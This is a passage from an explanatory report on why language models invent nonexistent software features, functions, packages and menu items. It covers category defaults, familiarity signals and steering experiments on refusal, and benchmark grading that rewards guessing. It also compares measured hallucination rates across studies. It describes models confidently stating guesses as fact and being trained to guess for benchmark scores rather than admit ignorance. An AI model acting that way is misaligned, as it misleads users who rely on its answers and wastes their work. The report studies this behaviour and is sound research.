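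When a model's training text doesn't say that an obscure product lacks a feature, and covers the product too thinly for the omission to be evidence, the model assumes the product has the features typical of its category. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on nonexistent concepts, cites several earlier studies that found models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in their training text. Its own results show that models behave much the same way with nonexistent concepts as with rare ones. These findings are consistent with this explanation but do not confirm it, since a model could also fabricate about rare things without drawing on their category.

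The default may also overstate how common a feature is. A model learns what video editors usually have from text about them, and most of that text is probably about the famous ones, which tend to have the most features. If 85% of the editors people write about have a stabilizer, the share among little-known editors could be much lower.

Filling a gap with a default can be useful when the designers intend it. Nikolakopoulos, Kaul and colleagues (2023), in *SAGE*, built a language model for Amazon's product catalogue that infers missing product details, including "common-sense defaults" that the product's text never mentions. The model can also label a detail as not applicable or as impossible to determine from the available information. An assistant that states every default as a fact doesn't warn the user that a detail may not apply or may be unknown.

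At a probability of 0.78, a model could sensibly tell the user that most editors have a stabilizer and that the Effects menu is a good place to look. "Open the Effects menu and click Stabilize" is too confident, because 22 out of every 100 claims like it would be false. The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of guesses in an answer. If a model listed ten features of the obscure editor, each with a probability of 0.78 and independent of the others, the whole list would be right only about 8% of the time.

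Real features are not independent. A stripped-down editor probably lacks several of them, and a full-featured one has most of them, so a list would be completely correct more than 8% of the time. The average number of false claims would still be 2.2 out of ten.

### Why names in code are easy to guess

Programmers like to name similar functions consistently. In Python's standard library, the modules (sections of a library) `json`, `pickle` and `marshal` save data and read it back, and each has a function called `load` for reading and one called `dump` for writing. A newer module, `tomllib`, handles a file format called TOML. It has `load` but no `dump`, because it was designed only to read. Someone who knew the other three modules would naturally write `tomllib.dump`, because the name fits the pattern.

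A user can often find a menu item from a roughly correct name, but a program has to call a function by its exact name. Because function names follow regular patterns, a model can guess the exact name surprisingly often. This rewards guessing, and the same regularity makes wrong guesses look just like correct ones. For example, the function `np.linear_regression` doesn't exist in NumPy, but it sounds plausible because another popular Python library, scikit-learn, has a tool called `LinearRegression`.

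The pattern can also come from within one library. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) describes a model that had to replace an old Android function, `setAudioStreamType`, with a newer one that uses the class `AudioAttributes`. The model wrote the constant `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, which does not exist in that class. The invented name looks like a blend of a word from the old function and the prefix of existing constants such as `CONTENT_TYPE_MUSIC` and `CONTENT_TYPE_SPEECH`.

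Researchers have sorted invented names by their resemblance to real ones, at least for packages. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) collected names from code that models wrote in Rust, where packages are called crates. About 45% of the nonexistent crates shared a name with something real that was not a crate, usually a module in Rust's standard library. The researchers suggest that the models may be carrying over a pattern from Python, where importing a module looks much like importing a package.

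For the remaining names, Zheng and colleagues counted how many single-character changes would turn each one into the nearest real crate's name. About 41% of the occurrences were one or two changes away, and 86% were within five. In about a third of the occurrences, the invented name lacked a hyphen that the real name had, as with `httpresponse` and `http-response`. They also found that 38.9% of the names that appeared more than ten times clearly came from another language or system, such as `queryparser` from Python and `winuser` from Windows.

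The spelling figures are weaker evidence than they look. Five character changes can replace most of a short name, and the Rust registry is so large that a random string of six letters may be close to a name in it. Zheng and colleagues don't report how close random strings come to registered names. Some of the names may also be extraction errors rather than inventions. The ten most frequent include `tu32`, `trefcell` and `thashset`, which look like the Rust names `u32`, `RefCell` and `HashSet` with a stray "t" in front, perhaps because the program that extracted them misread a tab character.

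Spelling is also a poor test of a category prior. `np.linear_regression` looks nothing like `polyfit`, the NumPy function that can fit a line, so a count of changed letters would class it as a wild invention, but it resembles names in other libraries. The 38.9% of frequent names that Zheng and colleagues traced to other languages and systems is therefore the more relevant figure. However, it concerns whole packages and shows only that the names exist elsewhere, not that the models took them from there.

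## Why does the model state a guess instead of admitting it does not know?

An assistant that sends the user straight to the Effects menu for a stabilizer is stating as fact something to which the model gave a probability of 0.78. Researchers have two explanations for this. One is that a signal inside the model responds to familiar names, and this is often enough to allow an answer. The other is that developers train and grade models in ways that reward guessing. The explanations are compatible, because training could determine how familiar a name must be before the model answers.

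### A signal for familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, call the signal entity recognition. They looked for it in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, and first tested which names the model had facts about. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the model complete statements about them, such as who directed a particular film. They labelled a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the names in between. The labels are approximate, since a model can correctly guess a fact about a name it knows nothing about.

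Ferrando and colleagues then compared the model's internal activity for the two groups. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which changes from layer to layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few patterns, chosen from many thousands. Researchers call these patterns latents or features, but they are unrelated to software features. For each latent, the researchers calculated how often it was active on known names and subtracted how often it was active on unknown ones. The latents that separated the groups best were in the middle layers, and some worked for all four kinds of names. One was active on *12 Angry Men*, a real film, and another on the nonexistent *20 Angry Men*.

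A latent can track familiarity without affecting what the model writes, so the researchers tested for an effect using a technique called steering. They asked a chat version of Gemma 2 100 questions about unknown names while adding a latent to its internal activity. Adding the unknown-name latent made the model refuse almost every question. It also made the model refuse a separate question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name latent made refusals slightly rarer. The model had declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but invented an answer when this latent was added. When the researchers changed the weights so that no part of the model could produce the unknown-name pattern, refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

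The latents came from the base model, which had not been trained to refuse. Pre-training therefore seems to produce the signal, and later training connects it to refusing.

### A default refusal that a familiar name switches off

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced more of the steps between reading a name and declining to answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Without the usual chat format, the model continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". It had no information about this person, but the sentence needed a sport to complete it. When a user asked the same question in a chat, the model apologized and said it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

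The researchers found a group of "can't answer" latents behind the apology. The chat format itself activated them, so the model seems to refuse by default unless something familiar in the question switches that default off. The name Michael Jordan activated "known answer" latents, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the researchers boosted the "known answer" latents in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

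The default can also switch off when it shouldn't. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it said that it could not confidently name one. Several of the "known answer" latents were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and the model refused to answer when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. Recognizing Karpathy's name was apparently enough to make the model answer, even though it lacked the information to answer correctly.

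Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge limits to this explanation. They often had to change the latents far beyond their normal levels to get an effect, and activating the "unknown name" latents was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Their method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successful ones.

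### From famous people to famous products

The Karpathy example has a close parallel in software, though this is an inference, because the experiments asked about people, films, songs and cities. Suppose a user asks a model how to do something in a famous video editor that has no feature for it. The model has seen the product's name thousands of times, so the name should suppress the default refusal. The model has no fact to report about the feature but has to write something, so it draws a likely menu item from its category prior. In the Karpathy example, the model similarly chose a well-known deep-learning paper because Karpathy works on deep learning.

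Soundslice probably fits this pattern too, since ChatGPT got enough right about the site to suggest that it recognized the name.

It is harder to explain why models invent features for little-known editors, since an unfamiliar name should leave the default refusal in place. The topic may be familiar even if the product is not. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that topics the model knows well can also suppress the "can't answer" latents, and a question about stabilizing footage is full of familiar terms. Many obscure programs also have names made of ordinary words, which the model may not recognize as unfamiliar. Researchers could test both ideas by asking the same question about a well-known editor, an obscure one and one with a nonsense name, and measuring the latents each time.

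### Does the model really use the signal?

Several groups repeated or extended this work in 2026. They confirmed that models carry information about familiarity, but they dispute that there is a single switch.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the two latents that Ferrando and colleagues had used for steering. Both still separated known names from unknown ones, scoring 0.87 and 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering with the unknown-name latent raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions. But steering pushes a latent well past any value it reaches on its own. When Che and Li set the unknown-name latent to a high value that it does reach on its own, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

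They also swapped values between matched questions about known and unknown names. Copying the unknown-name latent's value into a question about a known name reproduced about 12% of the usual difference in abstention, again within the range of chance. In one test involving software, models answered more accurately when a question used a product's common name, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free*, than when it used a rare alias such as BFP4F. Copying the model's entire internal state for the common name into the question with the alias recovered nearly all of the 11-point gain, so that state contains the information that improves accuracy. The known-name latent carries little of this information, since copying it alone recovered none of the gain.

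A broader measure of familiarity, the average difference in activity between known and unknown names, did better in some respects. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this difference into questions about known names reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention, but removing it from questions about unknown names eliminated only 7%. In Gemma 2, copying it reproduced only 27%, while removing it eliminated 61%. Removing it may have little effect in Llama because other mechanisms can produce the same refusal.

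A model can also detect a made-up name and still answer. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 about places such as Norlandia, which does not exist. A simple classifier perfectly distinguished made-up names from real ones using the model's internal activity, yet the model fabricated an answer for about 70% of the made-up ones. Norlandia is an easy case because it looks invented, but the activity also separated obscure real names from common ones almost perfectly. Pushing the model's activity along the direction that best separated the names made it fabricate more.

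Models differ in whether they act on the signal that a name is unfamiliar. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested twelve models from four families with questions about Polish people and places. Classifiers could separate real names from fabricated ones in every family, but only Gemma-4-12B spontaneously refused to answer. Steering it towards unfamiliarity raised its refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100%, and steering it towards familiarity cut its refusals about unknown names from 73% to zero. Qwen3-14B answered confidently throughout, although it was right only 16% of the time even about the most popular tenth of the names.

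Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found that even a model's refusals may have little to do with what it knows. The small model Qwen3-1.7B was asked 784 questions and refused 147. All 147 were about events after its training data ended, and nearly all named a year. It refused none of the 296 questions about earlier events, though it got 156 of them wrong. If larger models behave similarly, they would be unlikely to refuse a question about a menu item, because such questions rarely contain a date.

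Kazei also steered the model towards refusing by changing its internal activity. Most of its wrong answers then began like refusals, but only about a third ended as refusals, and the rest still gave an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same opening words, without changing its internal activity, worked equally well. Steering the other way turned most refusals into false answers but left correct answers intact. Kazei concludes that the steering controls how the reply opens rather than the knowledge behind it.

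### Why pre-training produces false statements

Entity recognition can explain why a model answers one question and refuses another, but not why it guesses so readily. Kalai and colleagues propose a statistical explanation, starting with the base model.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a hypothetical test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are true statements from the training text, and the other half are plausible false statements picked at random. Any language model can take the test by accepting each statement to which it assigns a probability above 1 divided by the number of plausible false statements, and rejecting the rest.

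Both kinds of mistake on the test lead to false statements when the model writes. Suppose that it accepts 10% of the false statements. Each of them has a probability above the threshold, so together they make up more than 10% of what the model writes. Now suppose that it also rejects 10% of the true statements. If its probabilities match the training text, about 10% of what it writes falls below the threshold. There are usually far too few true statements to fill that 10% at such low probabilities, so most of it must be false. The model has misjudged 10% of the test, but about 20% of its own statements are false. The general result is:

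err ≥ 2 × err(test) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err(test) is the share of test items it misclassifies. |V| is the number of plausible statements that are true, |E| is the number that are false, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training text at the threshold. The result would not apply to a model that always wrote "I don't know", but such a model would be very bad at predicting its training text, which is the purpose of pre-training.

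Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorize them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of seeing something new from the share of things seen only once so far. The full theorem subtracts corrections that shrink as the training data grows. For a perfectly calibrated model, they would reduce the minimum from 20% to about 8% with a million training examples and to about 18% with 100 million.

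The birthday result applies only partly to software. Features follow patterns, so a model can guess many of them correctly without having read about them. The result applies much better to arbitrary details that appear on a single page of documentation, such as a default time limit.

### When is a guess worth making?

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage a model from admitting ignorance, even though later training ought to teach it to do so. They examined ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's changes to software pass a set of tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, guessing never lowers a model's score, so to maximize its score the model should claim even the unusual feature that had a probability of only 0.06.

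Asking the model not to guess may not stop it from guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

They propose telling the model how much a wrong answer costs. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence that the test demands. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is:

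p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile if this is greater than zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) turns the condition into p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The −pt on each side cancels, leaving p > t, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above t. The table applies this rule to the stabilizer.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence required (t) | Average score for a claim with p = 0.78 | Better choice |
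|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.78 | State it |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.56 | State it |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.12 | State it |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.20 | Withhold it |

Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3. Guessing and admitting ignorance are equally good when the penalty is about 3.5. For a user who saves one minute with a right answer and loses ten with a wrong one, the penalty is 10, so the model should say it does not know.

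This rule suggests how the two explanations fit together. The familiarity signal comes from pre-training, but later training determines what the model does with it. If grading doesn't penalize wrong answers, a model scores well when almost any familiar word or name is enough for it to answer. Developers also train models to refuse. According to Ferrando and colleagues, Google's report on Gemma 2 mentions training data that encourages refusals, and Kazei notes that Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions it had been answering confidently but wrongly. Such differences in training could explain why Gemma-4-12B refuses and Qwen3-14B does not, but nobody has shown this directly. Researchers could test it by training the same model under two different penalties for wrong answers and comparing how easily a familiar name suppresses its refusals.

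### Objections and replies

The argument depends on what counts as true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala had no notion of truth beyond the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinated, by definition, whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, so even a correct guess about an undocumented menu item would count as a hallucination. The framework also covered only text generated without a prompt, whereas people ask assistants questions. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 version addresses much of this by including prompts and "I don't know" and by dividing statements into valid ones and errors. It still assumes error-free training text, but errors in that text should only increase the number of false statements.

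Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models that match their training text well. They are replying to others who have argued that it is inevitable in general, which would mean better grading could achieve little. A program with a database of answers and a calculator, for example, would never hallucinate if it answered the questions they cover and said "I don't know" to everything else, though it would be far less useful than an assistant.

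Web search reduces hallucinations, but when a search finds no answer, a test without penalties for wrong answers still rewards guessing. This is likely to happen often when the question is about a feature that doesn't exist, because documentation seldom mentions what a product lacks.

Kalai and colleagues concede that real answers do not divide neatly into right, wrong and "I don't know". Their framework counts a list of ten features as an error whether one feature is invented or all ten are. It also has no obvious way to score a hedged reply, such as "most editors have a stabilizer", although that may be the most useful answer.

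The connection between benchmarks and training may be the weakest part of this explanation. A benchmark affects a model only if developers choose or train models to do well on it. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing is the best strategy on such tests, but they don't show how much of a model's guessing results from them.

### Knowing more and guessing less

If knowledge and willingness to admit ignorance are separate, a model could improve at one without improving at the other. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures both with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, which models answer without web search or other tools. The instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

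The questions come from authoritative sources, including documentation published by a product's own makers. Published examples include which version of NumPy first let a particular function accept an empty list for one of its parameters, and which Python command-line option has the same effect as a certain environment setting. These questions concern features that exist, so a wrong answer may invent an option or just give the wrong version number for a real feature.

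A grading model sorts the answers into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstained (a). Jackson and colleagues calculate three figures from these counts:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the percentage of questions a model answered wrongly, instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer, out of all the questions it failed to answer correctly. A model that was right 90% of the time and guessed wrongly on everything else would therefore have a hallucination rate of 100%, although only one answer in ten was false.

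When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero on the index. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 and had the best result in software engineering. The accuracy figures and most of the hallucination rates below come from Jackson and colleagues, and the hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus comes from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The last column is calculated from the other two.

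| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered the same share of questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to about ten more questions in every hundred. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered far fewer questions correctly than either and abstained far more often. Excluding partial answers, about 58% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 56% for GPT-5, so its low hallucination rate doesn't make its answers trustworthy. Larger open models tended to answer more questions correctly, but they did not consistently guess less.

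Jackson and colleagues acknowledge an obvious weakness in the index. A model that refused every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth. They reply that no model came close to this, since even the one that answered least often attempted 42% of the questions. They also suggest a penalty of half a point for each wrong answer, under which a model that answered every question and got half of them right would score 25 and beat one that never answered.

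Newer models do much better. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision, dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. By the start of November, Gemini 4 Carbon led the index with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

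The formulas imply that Fable 5.1, which scored 46 with an accuracy of 68%, answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, which gives it a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon was right about 59% of the time and wrong only about 5% of the time. Fable 5.1 therefore knew more of the answers but gave more than four times as many wrong ones.

Which of the two is better depends on how much harm a mistake does. The index deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever the answer is more likely to be right than wrong, as with the claim about the stabilizer. Without a penalty, Fable 5.1 would beat Gemini 4 Carbon by 68 points to 59. With a penalty of 9, the same answers would earn Gemini 4 Carbon about 17 points per hundred questions and Fable 5.1 about −130, although a model told about the higher penalty might well abstain more often.

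## How often do models invent packages, functions and menu items on ordinary tasks?

The questions in AA-Omniscience are deliberately hard, so its results don't show how often a model invents something during routine work. Other researchers have mostly used tasks that have a real solution and mention nothing fictional. If a model responds to such a task with a nonexistent package or function, the user did nothing to prompt the invention.

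### The baseline for packages

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) gave 16 models thousands of Python and JavaScript coding requests. About half were popular questions from Stack Overflow. A language model wrote the rest from the official descriptions of widely downloaded packages, so at least one suitable package should have existed for each of these.

The models wrote 576,000 code samples. To find out which packages the code needed, the researchers collected any install commands in the answers. They also asked the model that wrote each sample which packages the code required and, separately, which packages would help with the original request. They then looked up every name in lists of all the packages on PyPI and npm. Their hallucination rate is the share of names that were missing from those lists.

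The three commercial models, all versions of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, invented an average of 5.2% of the packages they named. The open models, whose weights anyone can download, averaged 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%, while the best open model, a small one from DeepSeek, had a rate of 13.63%. Altogether, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

A user who asked only for code would not have seen some of these names. Two of the three methods prompt the model directly for packages, which may lead it to list some even when the code needs none.

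### Why the same names come back

The software that runs a model usually picks each token partly at random, so an invented name could be due to chance. To test this, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same invented name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back.

For many of these prompts, the nonexistent package was the model's usual answer. Chance cannot explain why 43% of the invented names appeared in all ten runs. A name with a 50% chance of appearing in each run would appear in all ten only about once in a thousand attempts. To have even a 50% chance of appearing in all ten, a name needs a probability of about 93% in each run. The 39% that never came back were probably much closer to accidents.

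The sample favours persistent names, because a name that a model produces nine times out of ten is far more likely to turn up in the initial test than one it produces once in a hundred. The 43% therefore applies to the inventions that users are likely to meet, and the share would be lower among all the names a model might invent.

Models still often invent packages when the randomness is removed altogether. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports results for eight models, including some small open ones. With ordinary settings, 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. When the software always chose the most probable token, 19.3% did not exist.

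These results suggest that the models have learned to consistently treat certain nonexistent packages as real. They don't show whether the models copied a claim that such a package exists or generalized from similar packages. Different models also tend to invent different names. In the test by Spracklen and colleagues, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one model.

Most of the models tested could usually tell real package names from invented ones when asked, even though they had used invented names in their own code. The researchers showed four models a mixture of real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. Three were right more than 75% of the time about names from their own code. The fourth, CodeLlama, called most names valid.

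### How far have the rates moved?

In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models in JavaScript, Python and Rust. The share of responses containing at least one invented package ranged from 0.22% to 46.15%, depending on the model and language. Each model gave 455 responses in each language (13 tasks, each phrased seven ways and repeated five times), so the lowest rate represents one response and the highest 210.

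Some of these requests were unusual. One task asks for a table in "StrombergDB", which appears to be fictional. One phrasing asks for five libraries for a task, whether or not five exist, and five JavaScript libraries for configuring an old network card would be hard to find. Krishna and colleagues found that requests built around nonexistent things led to inventions nearly twice as often as the others, and the rates above include both kinds of request.

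JavaScript had the lowest average rate, 14.7%, compared with 23.1% for Python and 24.7% for Rust. Krishna and colleagues suggest that registry size may contribute. At the time, npm listed about 3.4 million packages, 20 times as many as the Rust registry, so a guessed name was more likely to match a real package by chance and pass a registry check, as `pywfm` did.

The newest measurement comes from Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026). In April 2026, Churilov gave the prompts from the 2024 study to five newer models, none of which could look anything up. In November, Churilov checked the names the models had produced against the live registries and corrected the earlier results.

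| Model | Invented share of all package mentions | Answers with an invented package | Requests that produced no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

Between one answer in 47 and one in 29 contained an invented package. GPT-5.4-mini has the worst result in the first column and the best in the second, mainly because it returned no usable code for almost a third of the requests and so had fewer chances to invent a package.

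The best rate has hardly changed since 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo's was 3.59%. The large gap between commercial and open models has disappeared in this group, since DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, has a rate close to the others. However, DeepSeek V3.2 is far larger than any open model in the 2024 test, and the 24.7% average in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* suggests that small open models still invent packages often.

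The 2024 figures are similar to Churilov's but only loosely comparable, because the methods differed. Churilov took package names from install commands and from import statements, the lines that load a package into a program. Spracklen and colleagues avoided import statements because the name in an import can differ from the name of the package. For example, a Python programmer installs `opencv-python` but imports `cv2`. Churilov at first counted some correct imports of this kind as inventions. Removing these and other false alarms lowered every model's rate by about a fifth, but the 2024 figures did not receive the same corrections.

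These rates have two other limits as a guide to current assistants. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so they may have been in the newer models' training data, which would make the rates too low. The five models are also no longer the newest, and they include none of the leaders in the November AA-Omniscience results.

All five models invented the same 104 names, slightly more than half of which were one character away from a registered package. Churilov suggests that the models may have read the same misleading pages or extended the same naming conventions too far. A convention seems to explain one published example, though it shows only one model's answer. While writing code with OpenTelemetry, a set of tools for monitoring software, Claude Haiku 4.5 imported a nonexistent package, `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger`. Jaeger is a real monitoring program, and the invented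 name fits the pattern of `@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http`, a real package that the same answer used correctly.

### Functions and parameters

Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues (2026) ran a demanding test of functions and parameters in *XREPOTEST*. They asked 14 models to write unit tests, which are short programs that check whether a function works, for 3,642 functions from real software projects written in Go, Rust, Julia, PHP and Ruby.

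In the standard version, a model saw little more than the function it had to test, while in another it saw the whole file containing that function. A good unit test often has to use other parts of the project, so a model that has not seen them must guess their names. The tasks were solvable with enough information, at least in Go, where 98% of an AI agent's attempts on a sample of functions passed when it could read the project's files and run its own tests.

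The researchers sorted the results of three models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B, by the errors their tests produced. They called one group of failures API hallucinations and divided it into four kinds:

- A phantom library is a package that does not exist.
- A non-existent API is a made-up function in a real package.
- A signature mismatch is a call to a real function with the wrong arguments.
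- The remaining failures mostly involve deprecated functions, which a library's makers have marked as out of date.

Nonexistent libraries and APIs are clearly inventions, while deprecated functions are not. A signature mismatch may involve an invented parameter or only the misuse of a real one.

When models writing Go tests could see the whole file, API hallucinations fell from 18.89% of tests to 14.35%. Phantom libraries fell from 23.2% of these hallucinations to 3.9%, while non-existent APIs rose from 71.2% to 85.9%. As shares of all Go tests, phantom libraries fell from about 4.4% to 0.6% and non-existent APIs from about 13.4% to 12.3%.

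| Kind of failure in Go | Share of API hallucinations, function only | Share of API hallucinations, whole file | Share of all tests, function only | Share of all tests, whole file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented package | 23.2% | 3.9% | 4.4% | 0.6% |
| Invented function | 71.2% | 85.9% | 13.4% | 12.3% |
| Wrong arguments | 5.5% | 10.2% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

When the models saw the file, invented packages almost vanished and invented functions became slightly less common, so functions made up a larger share of the remaining inventions. Invented packages probably fell more because a Go file lists all the packages it imports at the top, but shows only the functions it uses.

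The other languages did not follow the same pattern. With the whole file, API hallucinations fell from 48% to 36% of all tests in Rust and hardly changed in Ruby. They rose from 48% to 50% in Julia and from 36% to 41% in PHP. Le Quang and colleagues suggest that a longer excerpt may give a model more opportunities to misuse a PHP framework.

Some of the inventions look like guesses from similar code. In a Go project, GPT-5.2 tried to read a result from a field called `Occurrences`, but the project had named it `occurrences`. Go programmers capitalize the names they want other packages to use, so the guess followed a real convention. In Julia, models tried to get the length of a list with Python's `len()` instead of Julia's `length()`.

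The classification probably includes some failures that are not inventions. For Go and Rust, the sorting program treats an undefined name as a sign of a fabricated API, but the same error can appear when a model forgets to import a real package. Writing tests for unfamiliar projects is harder than most requests for programming help, so the 12% to 13% figure for invented functions does not measure the rate for everyday questions.

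### Menus and commands in graphical programs

People who ask for help with a video editor or a spreadsheet usually want to know where to click. The study by Khurana and colleagues, with 16 people using PowerPoint and Excel, still comes closest to measuring such help. Participants were given tasks such as building an animated project timeline or using linear regression to predict sales from income. The programs can do these tasks, and the researchers had worked out the correct steps in advance.

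The researchers rated the plain GPT-4 assistant's instructions as 37.5% accurate on average for PowerPoint and 45% for Excel. For an assistant with access to the documentation, the ratings were 64.4% and 65.7%. Vague instructions and real commands that do not suit the task can also lower these ratings, so they do not measure how often the assistants invented features.

The study is more informative about what happens after a wrong answer. No participant fully completed a task with either assistant. Ten of the 16 could not match wrong instructions to anything in the program's menus, and only three recognized that a language model is not always factual. Some blamed themselves for not knowing Excel or PowerPoint well enough. Six wondered whether the instructions were for a different version of the software, a sensible suspicion since editions of PowerPoint differ. Half of the participants still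 rated the plain assistant's help with PowerPoint as accurate.

No later study appears to have counted how often current models invent menu items, so graphical software is the least measured part of the subject. The figures for invented packages are a poor guide to menu items, because a model can learn package names from millions of programs that import them, while the names of menu commands appear mainly in manuals, tutorials and forum posts. Models may invent menu items more often than packages, but this is untested.

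A fairly simple test could measure how often models invent menu commands and settings. Researchers could list all the commands and settings in one version of a program, ask a model how to do tasks the program supports, and check every command in the answers against the list. Testing both a famous program and an obscure one would also show whether models invent more when their training data contains less about the product.

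### Why the percentages are not comparable

The studies differ in what they count and in what they divide it by.

| Study | What it counts | Denominator | Models | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | Package names missing from PyPI or npm | All package names the models gave | 16, including GPT-4 Turbo | 2024, conference version 2025 | 5.2% commercial, 21.7% open |
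| Krishna and colleagues | Responses with a package that was missing or newer than the model's training data | All responses | 11, including GPT-4o | January 2025 | 0.22% to 46.15% |
| *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* | Nonexistent Python packages | All Python package names the models gave | 8, including small open models | August 2026 | 24.7% |
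| Churilov | Package names that did not exist when the model wrote them | All packages in install commands and imports | 5, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Tests in April 2026, names checked in November | 3.63% to 5.02% |
| Le Quang and colleagues | Go tests that failed through an API hallucination | All Go tests | 3 of the 14 models | August 2026 | 18.89% with the function only |
| Khurana and colleagues | Accuracy of instructions, not inventions | Correct steps worked out by the researchers | GPT-4 without documentation | 2024 | 37.5% PowerPoint, 45% Excel |

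Different methods can give very different rates for the same model. A blog post by the researcher Lanyado reported that GPT-3.5 invented packages 24.2% of the time and GPT-4 22.2%. A later study by Spracklen and colleagues measured 5.76% and 4.05%.

Small counting decisions also affect the measured rate. Python's standard library modules need no installation, so a model is right to use them even if PyPI does not list them. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* does not count these names as inventions. If it did, its rate for Python would be 32.3% instead of 24.7%.

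An average also depends on which models it covers. When researchers pool all the package names, models that list more packages affect the average more. One small Qwen model in the same study produced 100,896 package names, 48,330 of them invented.

Gao and colleagues, who reviewed 60 papers, see a need for unified ways to evaluate hallucinations in code. Until those exist, comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies, but a difference found in one study may not appear in another. For example, Spracklen and colleagues found more invented packages in JavaScript than in Python, but Churilov used the same prompts and found more in Python for all five models.

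## What happens when the question itself names a feature that does not exist?

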